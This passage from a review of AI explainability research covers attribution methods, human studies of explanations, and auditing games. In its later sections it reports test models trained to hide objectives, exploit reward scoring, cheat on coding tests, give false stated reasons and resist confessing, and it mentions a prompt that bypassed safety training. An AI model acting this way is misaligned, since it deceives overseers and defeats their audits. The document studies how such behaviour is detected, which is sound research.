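*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It first finds the neurons that contributed to an output, then gives each one an *attribution profile*, which records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It groups neurons with similar profiles and tries to separate those that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output. Among the loan model's neurons that respond to "car loan", for example,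 those that make "Declined" more likely would form one group and those that make "Approved" more likely would form another.

A language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and a second model tries to predict the group's profile from each description. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is similar to counterfactual simulatability, except that the second model predicts the behavior of a group of neurons rather than the output of the whole model.

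Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on questions about state capitals, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For input tokens, human labels scored 0.78 on average and ADAG's scored almost the same, 0.77. For effects on the output, ADAG's labels scored 0.81 and the human labels 0.65. Choosing the best of several candidates probably gave ADAG an advantage. Its labels scored lower than the human ones on some groups, including the one that makes "Austin" more likely, where its label for input tokens scored 0.44 and the human label 0.67.

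These scores measure how well a description fits a group of neurons, not whether the graph left out other causes. ADAG's tracing method also leaves out the steps that determine where attention goes, and good descriptions would not supply them. Arora and colleagues did find groups that influenced the harmful medical advice the same model gave after a prompt bypassed its safety training. Changing these groups altered the model's behaviour, which is better evidence of a causal role than a high description score.

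### Contrasting two outputs inside the network

Most of these methods explain why a model gave a certain output, and many of the causes they find would have been the same for a different output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that compares two outputs to the same prompt. It estimates how much each feature contributed to one output and subtracts its contribution to the other.

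For a single output, the contribution of a feature at one token of the prompt is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector at a middle layer, ā is the average of such vectors over many prompts, and d is the direction that represents the feature. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activations is g, and the loss is lower when the output is more probable. The result approximates how much the loss would rise if the feature had its average value.

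Suppose a feature for heavy debt has an activation 3 units above average. Each unit lowers the loss for "Declined" by 0.2 and raises the loss for "Approved" by 0.1, so the feature contributes 0.6 to "Declined" and −0.3 to "Approved". The difference is 0.9, so the feature made the odds of "Declined" relative to "Approved" about 2.5 times as high. A feature for one-word answers might contribute 0.5 to both outputs, so its difference would be 0 and it would drop out of the comparison.

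This is a contrastive explanation that refers to the model's internals, with the second output as the foil. It limits breadth by leaving out whatever the two outputs have in common. It has little depth, because it examines one layer and does not trace what activated the features or how they affected later layers.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it to study behaviour over many prompts rather than to explain single outputs. They took a model that had learned to give false health information and had become harmful in other ways too, and collected 35 pairs of harmful and acceptable answers. They ranked the features by their average difference and tested the top 100 by strengthening or weakening them. More of these features changed the behaviour than in a comparison set of 100, chosen because their activations differed most between this model and a harmless one. The same was true of a second model,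 which sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it should not have.

The same feature ranked highest in both studies. It responded to angry political writing, and strengthening it increased both kinds of bad behaviour. Someone reading the two sets of answers might not have guessed that they shared a cause.

Like the simple gradient estimate for circuits, the method can miss an important feature where the slope is flat. The follow-up tests strengthen a feature until the model misbehaves, which shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not how much it contributed to a particular answer. To measure that, a researcher could return to the original prompt, set the feature to its average value and compare the probabilities of the two answers.

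## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Researchers who test explanations on people measure up to three outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they believe they understand it, and what they can do after reading it. A loan applicant might rate an explanation highly and feel sure she understands it, but be unable to say which change would get her the loan.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which only about 20 per cent of evaluations of explainable AI included a user study. About 5 per cent had real users carry out their real task.

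### How people judge everyday explanations

Psychologists have found that people do not always choose the most probable explanation. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva's review *Causal Explanation* describes an experiment about diseases on an alien planet. One disease caused both of a patient's symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. Many participants chose the single disease even when the diseases' frequencies made the pair more likely. This preference disappeared when the experimenter told participants outright that the pair was more likely.

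Pacer and Lombrozo later investigated what people count when they judge how simple an explanation is. Suppose one doctor blames a patient's symptoms on pneumonia and a cancer, and another blames them on pneumonia, a cancer and an HIV infection that contributed to both. The second doctor names more causes but leaves only one of them unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo found that participants favoured explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and found no evidence that the total number of causes mattered. People may therefore prefer a deeper explanation if it traces several causes back to one source. This preference could mislead them about a neural network, which may reach an answer along separate paths, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

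People also prefer some causes in a chain to others. In experiments that Denis Hilton, John McClure and Robbie Sutton published in 2010, people tended to select a deliberate human action over a physical event, and the probabilities of the events did not fully explain this preference. A refused applicant might find "a manager set the limit at 40 per cent" more satisfying than an accurate description of the chain of features inside the network.

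Strevens and Garfinkel advise leaving out details that made no difference to an event. In *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation*, Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues tested whether people like explanations that follow this advice. Participants read about a landslide and rated three explanations of it. The abstract one mentioned a steep slope, fine sand and sparse vegetation. The concrete one gave the slope's angle, the grain size and the percentage of the hill covered by plants. The third added irrelevant facts to the concrete one, such as that the plants were inedible.

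Participants preferred the concrete explanation to the abstract one and did not penalise the irrelevant facts. However, they preferred more detail only when it made the cause clear. They did not prefer "he was regularly exposed to carbon dioxide at the level of 3000ppm" to a description of the level as very high, presumably because few people know what 3,000 parts per million means.

Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that people explaining a single event usually look back at it, for example to decide who was responsible, and that specific details matter more for that purpose than for preventing future events. An applicant might therefore prefer to read that she repays 1,410 euros a month, although the 40 per cent limit would be more useful to her when she applies again. Bradley's combination of a specific base and a general link would give her both figures.

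Technical detail can also make a poor explanation look better. In experiments by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, untrained adults and neuroscience students, but not experts, rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. References to layers and features might similarly impress lay readers of an AI explanation. The effect probably has a limit, since Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to overly technical explanations.

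### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to overestimate how thoroughly they understand how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, apparently because writing out the steps exposed gaps they had not noticed.

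The fall was much smaller for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots. People overestimated their understanding most for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, which suggests that they mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they worked together. An attribution graph might cause the same mistake, since it shows many parts of a model.

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who receive explanations of AI. They gave local explanations based on Shapley values to 40 people in a supervised study and 107 crowd workers, who used them to try to work out how a model behaved in general. Participants became less confident in their understanding after the researchers tested it. Ratings that people give before such a test are therefore weak evidence that an explanation worked.

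### Soundness and completeness

Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished an explanation's soundness from its completeness. Soundness, which is close to faithfulness, is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system. Completeness is how much of the whole system it describes. This measure differs from the scores for attribution graphs, which concern a single prompt.

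Kulesza and colleagues had 17 people use a music recommender with one of four sets of explanations. The sets varied in soundness (how accurately they described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they described). One set was high on both, one was medium on both, and each of the other two was high on one and low on the other. The researchers then assessed what the participants believed about how the system chose songs.

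Participants who received the soundest and most complete explanations understood the system best, and completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. More complete explanations also made people more likely to think reading them was worth the effort. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

This is some evidence against very simplified explanations, but only about four people used each version. The most complete version was short enough for a person to read, because a music recommender uses a limited number of kinds of information. The result supports telling people about more of the factors a system considers, but it doesn't support giving them a full record of its computation.

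### Length and preferred detail

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Menaka Narayanan and colleagues showed online participants a set of rules, a case and a recommendation, and asked them to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules. More complex sets of rules generally made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on their accuracy. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did, so word count alone is not enough to measure how hard an explanation is to read.

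In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) studied explanations for devices with very little display space. On a computer, 44 participants watched short first-person videos of everyday activities and imagined they were wearing the camera. A simulated smartwatch next to the video then displayed a recommendation from a language model, such as opening a music app, which they could accept or dismiss. Each participant tried four versions: no explanation, a full-text explanation, a short list, and a list that appeared automatically only when the system had low confidence in the recommendation. The list named the person's presumed goal, activity and location, and an object they were using.

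The list added less than half as much time to people's decisions as the full text did, compared with no explanation. Participants also found the list less demanding to read. They rated their understanding of the AI about one point higher on a seven-point scale with either type of explanation than with none, and the difference between the types was not statistically significant. They were somewhat less satisfied with the list than with the text, although this difference narrowly missed significance for the list that was always visible (p = 0.053).

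In interviews, 24 participants praised the detail of the full text, while 15 thought the list contained redundant information. These comments concern different qualities, since a short list can still be redundant.

The always-visible list also raised the share of recommendations people accepted by about 7 percentage points compared with no explanation. This is hard to interpret as a benefit because the system had low confidence in half of the recommendations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

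Kraft and colleagues found a different preference among eight professional sleep scorers, who mark brief disturbances called arousals in patients' overnight recordings. An AI system suggested where arousals began and highlighted the parts of the recording that mattered most to each suggestion. The scorers could choose a brief, medium or detailed version of this local explanation. Six preferred the medium version, two the detailed one and none the brief one. All eight described the explanations as completely understandable.

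These scorers may have wanted more detail than many of the smartwatch users because of their task, their expertise, or both. A sleep scorer has reason to study a signal closely and knows how to read it, whereas someone deciding whether to open an app may want only a quick look. With a sample of eight, the result is only weak evidence about other professionals. Kraft and colleagues also did not compare how accurately people worked at each level of detail, so the medium version, though the most popular, may not have been the most useful.

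### Seeing how a model works and catching its mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people do better when they can see how a model works. In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how much weight the model gave each fact, and others saw only its prediction.

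People who could see the weights of the two-fact model predicted its outputs better, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. A loan officer could similarly concentrate on how a model weighed an applicant's debts and overlook a misplaced decimal point in the debt figure.

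Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information overloaded people. Kraft and colleagues cite the study as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Overload would be a reason to show people less, while automation bias would be a reason to make them check the model's answer. Kraft and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to think the decision through.

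Kraft and colleagues' experiment shows how much the conclusion can depend on the standard of success. The scorers first marked some recordings alone, then revised their marks with the AI's help. The researchers compared the marks with both a consensus of human experts and the annotations from the dataset used to train the AI. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when someone misses real events or marks false ones.

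| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers after AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of human experts | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Annotations of the kind used to train the AI | 0.42 | 0.56 |

With the AI's help, the scorers found more real arousals but also accepted more false ones, as judged by the consensus, so their average score against it did not change. Their score against the training standard improved considerably. The AI had therefore moved their scoring towards that standard, which is useful only if a clinic wants to adopt it. The consensus is also an imperfect reference, because the experts agreed with one another only slightly. It also included the marks that the scorers had made alone, which probably favoured their unaided scores.

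These averages combine two kinds of help. In one, the scorers saw only the AI's suggestions, and in the other they also saw explanations, confidence scores and the threshold for making a suggestion. When scorers used the AI to review their own marks, their F1 scores relative to the AI's own score were about 30 per cent higher with the extra information than with suggestions alone. But each condition used a different recording, and the AI had done worse on the one with the extra information, which raised the ratio. The scorers' actual F1 scores were 0.59 with the extra information and 0.52 without it, a difference of about 13 per cent. When the AI helped from the start, the relative scores did not differ significantly.

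Explanations also lengthened the median review from 38 minutes to 66, although the protocol required the scorers to engage with the explanations. The scorers still strongly preferred having them. On a ten-point scale, they rated the AI 8.8 for trust and 9.0 for usefulness with explanations, and 7.3 and 7.4 without.

In this study, what the scorers liked and believed was a poor guide to how well they performed. All eight said the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions, but with both kinds of help combined, they could not reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One scorer thought the AI had marked 95 per cent of the arousals correctly, yet this scorer had the lowest F1 score of the group against the consensus, both with and without help.

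Kulesza's study favours fuller explanations, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment study found that showing how a model works can do harm. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Kulesza assessed people's beliefs about the system. The closest measure in the apartment study was how well people predicted the model's outputs, and seeing the weights helped with this too when there were only two. The harm appeared when people had to notice that the model was wrong, which required attention to the apartment as well as the model.

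Expertise may account for other differences. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones gained no significant benefit. But more detail may not always be better for novices. One of the sleep scorers warned that newcomers might be tempted to rely too readily on help given from the start.

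### Contrastive explanations and learning

A contrastive explanation can correct a particular mistake if it compares the AI's answer with the one the reader would have given. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 628 participants in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Some participants received explanations that justified only the AI's choice, while others received explanations of how that choice differed from the one a person would probably have made.

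People who had received the contrastive explanations later made better decisions without the AI than those who had received ordinary ones, and they did no worse while they had its help. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating, because it measures a skill people kept after the explanations were gone. It also supports Harding and colleagues' view that a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes. The method works only if the system can predict the mistaken choice. With a refused loan the foil is usually obvious, but a system that trains loan officers would have to guess which fact each trainee had misjudged.

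Studies of counterfactual explanations often collect only people's ratings. Marharyta Domnich and colleagues (2025) analysed how 206 people rated such explanations on overall satisfaction and seven more specific qualities. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted that the changes would produce the desired outcome. Completeness also contributed, while complexity was largely independent of the other ratings. A bank could therefore satisfy a loan applicant with a feasible suggestion that she trusts, even if following it would not get her the loan.

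### What people infer from missing information

Readers may also believe that an explanation contains more than it does. In September 2026, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined this with a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score:

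- a feature importance chart, a local explanation based on Shapley values
- a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest changes that would lead to a better score
- a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact about the applicant changed and the others stayed the same

The participants generally read what the explanations showed correctly, but when a question went beyond that, they rarely said that the explanation could not answer it. Four of the nine used the feature importance chart to predict what would happen if a value increased. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual explanation had been the most important for the original score. All nine treated the steepness or shape of a curve as a measure of importance.

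These inferences sound reasonable but can be wrong. For example, Applicant B's income counted against her, but a slightly higher income would not have changed the decision. An explanation can lead a reader to make a useless change even when everything it includes is accurate.

Giving people all three explanations together did not reliably correct their mistakes. One participant had ranked the facts by the shape of their curves, and took a similar ranking in the feature importance chart as proof that this method was right. Others ignored explanations that did not fit what they already believed. A chatbot that supplied a suitable explanation for each question also failed to correct many mistakes, because it never explained why the first explanation could not answer the question.

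Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, each of whom saw either feature importance charts or curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer a question and why. A third group's chatbot did the same and also offered another explanation that could answer the question. All participants then took a test on two new applicants without the chatbot, and could answer "cannot tell from this explanation".

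| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits disclosed | Limits disclosed and second explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who practiced with the chatbots also did better on the questions that the feature importance chart could answer, so answering "cannot tell" more often cannot fully explain their improvement. However, the groups with chatbots spent several more minutes on the study. The online experiment also had no group that received a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so it cannot show how much the second explanation would have helped by itself.

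When people were told the limits of the feature importance charts, they also rated the same charts as less adequately detailed. Offering a second explanation removed this effect, and disclosing limits had no significant effect on ratings of the curves. The people who gave the lower ratings were better at recognising what the chart could not show. A company that chose explanations by satisfaction ratings might therefore drop a warning that helped its customers.

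### Layered explanations

A layered explanation starts with a short account and lets the reader ask for more detail. This seems a natural way to serve readers who want different amounts of information. Wang and colleagues cite Springer and Whittaker, who suggested that users might benefit from simplified explanations at first because transparency can be distracting.

The smartwatch experiment is a partial test of this idea. One version displayed the list automatically only when confidence was low, and users had to press a button to see it at other times. Thirty participants disliked the extra effort, although 15 found this version quick and easy. People were also less satisfied with the AI's recommendations than when the list was always visible. Pressing a button adds proportionally more work to accepting a suggestion on a watch than to reading a letter about a refused loan, so layering may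 suit the loan applicant better.

A more serious difficulty is that readers must first recognise that they need the next layer. Xuan's interviewees usually filled gaps with assumptions, and someone who has done this has no reason to open the next layer. Once the online participants had a chatbot and had to ask it at least five questions about each sample applicant, 77.5 per cent of their questions went beyond the explanation on display. People may therefore want more information than a short explanation contains, but this result does not show how many would have asked for it without the requirement.

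The first layer should probably describe its own limits. For the loan, it could state that the model declined the application because repayments were 47 per cent of income, above the limit of 40, and that lowering them by 210 euros a month would reverse the decision. It could add that this does not show how a change in employment would affect the decision, and link to an answer. An auditor could open a further layer about the model's internals. These experiments support parts of this design, especially disclosing limits, but none tested the whole design on a language model.

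### Showing people the inside of a language model

Few studies have given lay users a true account of what happens inside a large language model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants saw a simple formula, and Xuan's model used six facts about each applicant. The smartwatch study prompted a language model to explain its own recommendations, but the explanations may not have described how the model reached those recommendations.

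Such self-written explanations can mislead people. In a 2023 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues measured the counterfactual simulatability of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is how well people can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The models' actual answers often differed from the predictions people made from the explanations. More plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions, so a reader's approval of an explanation did not indicate how well it described the model's behaviour.

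*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) came closer to testing an account of a model's internals. ELIA is a web application that analyses OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One page shows how much each input token influenced the output, and another compares the model's activations on a prompt with those for known kinds of task. A third page traces features through the layers in a circuit graph. A separate vision-language model describes each display in plain language.

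Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95 per cent right on average, students with intermediate experience of language models 98 per cent, and experts 100 per cent. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that the system had reduced barriers to understanding.

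The scores do not support much of this conclusion. Almost everyone got almost everything right, so the test could hardly detect differences between groups, and 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. No comparison group saw the displays without the plain-language descriptions, so the students might have done just as well without them, or the questions might have been easy. Computer science students are also not typical lay users.

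The interviews were less encouraging than the scores. Users often relied on the person running the session for context, and the main circuit graph overwhelmed many of them. They liked a smaller view for exploring part of the graph. They also asked for summaries and for complexity that adapted to the user, which is a form of layering.

Eidt and Feldhus also checked whether the descriptions were faithful, and their system verified 45 of 46 claims about the main circuit graphs. It compared the claims with the data behind each graph, and for more abstract claims it prompted the model that had written the descriptions to judge whether each claim was plausible. A description could pass this check and still misdescribe OLMo-2 if the graph was wrong. In separate tests, ablating the traced features changed the output's probability more than ablating random ones, so the graphs included some real causes.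 The students' scores show only that they could answer questions about the displays. A researcher could test whether they had learned how OLMo-2 works by asking them to predict its answers to new prompts or the effect of suppressing a feature.

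## Experiments with auditors and interpretability tools

An auditor predicting how a model will behave on untested cases can study its answers, its internals, or both. Studying internals takes more work and requires access to the weights, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the auditor more accurate than studying answers alone. Researchers test this by giving only some auditors an interpretability tool and comparing how often each group is right.

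### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a trait that it doesn't admit to, and investigators who don't know the trait try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found this objective.

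Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed.

Suppose a bank's model has a hidden tendency to refuse applicants from one district. An agent that can only chat with the model discovers this in 6 of 16 attempts, and an agent that also has an interpretability tool discovers it in 10 of 16. The tool's uplift is

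10/16 − 6/16 = 0.25

or 25 percentage points.

Uplift measures how useful a tool is, not how completely it describes the model. A full record of the activations would include every internal cause of the refusals, but it would give no uplift if the agent couldn't find the relevant numbers. A single clue that the model responds to postcodes might lead the agent to the answer, even though it omits nearly all of the causal history. Uplift also depends on what the agent could learn without the tool, so even a very accurate tool would add nothing if the model's answers already mentioned the district.

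### Tools that describe activations in words

Sparse autoencoders give an auditor a list of active features, which she then has to interpret. Two newer tools produce sentences instead.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study, or of the model it came from, trained further on about a million examples, such as questions about a hidden system prompt. A researcher runs the model under study on a prompt and records its activations at some of the tokens. She then writes a question for the oracle and adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in the question. For a loan application, she might ask which facts about the applicant the activations contain.

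Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One group of 20 models hinted at a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Across four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat all earlier internal methods, and on three of the tasks they also matched or beat the best prompting-only method.

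The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often make wrong guesses, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express doubt. The oracles also don't show how they arrived at an answer.

The second tool is the natural-language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that one copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the descriptions became more informative during training, although the only goal was to rebuild the activations.

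A description that allows accurate reconstruction of a single activation is complete in the sense that it preserves most of what the activation contains. But an activation can contain facts that don't affect the answer. "An applicant from the northern district with heavy debts" might allow accurate reconstruction without indicating whether the district or the debts led to the refusal.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

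Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team instilled each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two further kinds of training to make the models less likely to confess, which gave four models for each behaviour.

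The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is lenient because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was true.

| Agent's access | Success rate |
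|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text continuation | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated answer openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. With each tool, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the responses. One tool had the model continue raw text, another had it write what the user might say next, and the third supplied the first words of the model's answer. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

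How well white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, worked depended on how the test model had been trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did between 3 and 4 points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

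White-box tools still made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with either of two automated black-box tools. The white-box tools therefore worked much better than ordinary chat, but had no advantage over a more effective method of prompting.

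Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never had the model continue raw text in two thirds of the attempts where it could have. In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agent then investigated these instead of the real one.

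The agent could also fail to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and didn't check for cheating. It made similar mistakes with written summaries of a model's conversations, so the problem isn't specific to internal evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

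### When the model explains itself

An auditor may not need to look inside a model that will state its real reasons when asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by controlling how truthful their models' explanations were. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to give only the decision, and a third learned to state a false rule based on entirely different facts.

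An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Sometimes it also received either the model's stated reasons for those ten decisions or the output of one internal tool for the same cases. The table shows how often its predictions were correct.

| Agent's information | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
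| Decisions and stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model was truthful, asking it for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The other internal tools did not reliably improve it.

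Relevance patching, the most successful internal method, is a refined gradient method that scores each fact by its influence on the decision. It needs access to the network but produces a local explanation. Circuit tracing, which describes the steps between the facts and the decision, didn't help. For this task, knowing which facts mattered was more useful to the agent than knowing how the network combined them.

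Zhong and colleagues also found that scores from the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into predicted tokens, mostly reflected which facts were in the input. About 47 per cent of the variation in its scores depended on which fact it was scoring, and only 2 per cent on whether the rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 and 56 per cent. A model may represent a car's colour clearly because the colour is in the description, even if its decision depends only on horsepower.

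A theorem in *Pando* sets a limit on how much any internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's stated reasons and W the tool's output. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, as well as X, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the stated reasons fully reveal the rule, I is 0 and no tool can help. If I is 0.005 nats, the right side is √0.0025 = 0.05, so the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. The difference can't be negative because an ideal auditor would ignore useless information, though real auditors sometimes act on it, as the agent in AuditBench did when it followed false confessions.

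The agents learned more from relevance patching than their predictive accuracy shows. On models that gave no explanation, patching raised the F1 score for naming the right facts from 62 to 78 per cent. The agents still had to work out the exact thresholds, much as an auditor might learn that repayments matter to a bank's model without learning that the limit is 40 per cent.

Relevance patching also helped more when the agent had fewer decisions to study. With three decisions instead of ten, it added about 10 points on models that gave no explanation or a false one. Zhong and colleagues chose the example decisions at random, but a real auditor could choose cases that distinguish between competing rules, which might reduce the benefit of examining the model's internals.

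### How the test model's training affects the result

A tool may fail on a test model because the training that instilled the hidden behaviour also damaged the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 of the models from *Pando* in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026). On a test of general conversation, these models scored about 86 per cent as high as the model Zhong and colleagues had made them from. Wang and colleagues retrained each model on the same hidden rule, this time with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its general abilities largely recovered. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities had recovered most.

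The damage can also make behavioural methods look worse than they are. Some of the original models had learned to answer with a single word, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who relied on questions would have learned little from such a model, so any internal tool would have looked better by comparison.

Wang and colleagues then trained medical models to have one of three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three internal tools they tried helped the agent find the racial bias. Steering towards honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale when the bias was towards treating young patients aggressively. The agent's performance without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

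Less damaged models were sometimes easier to read and sometimes harder. Among models with the racial bias, the activations of those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, but among models with a gender bias, the activations of those that were better at conversation revealed less. These are correlations, so they don't show that the damage itself changed the results. They agree with earlier work by Andrzej Szablewski and colleagues, who found that conclusions about interpretability tools depended strongly and unpredictably on how the test models had been trained. A tool's uplift on one set of test models is therefore weak evidence about its uplift on another.

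Test models can also be unrealistically easy to audit. Julian Minder and colleagues found that training on a narrow behaviour leaves obvious traces in the activations. An auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. This method wouldn't work if an ordinary phrase in the prompt caused the behaviour.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, avoids this problem by studying behaviour that nobody implanted. Its researchers built an automated system called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and looks for the causes by editing the prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots. The system has four steps:

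1. *Sample.* The model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. *Screen.* A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behaviour in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers after each edit and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A judge, also a language model, scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

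In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two parameters were called "max" and "min", but only "min" was accurate. With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, the function returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names were therefore a cause of the mistake, but this result doesn't show how they affected Gemma's computation.

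The CHIVE researchers rely only on the measured effects of edits, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The true claims are about edits that changed it by at least 50 points, and the false ones are about edits that changed it by no more than 15. The false claims are plausible, since the agent had thought each edit worth testing.

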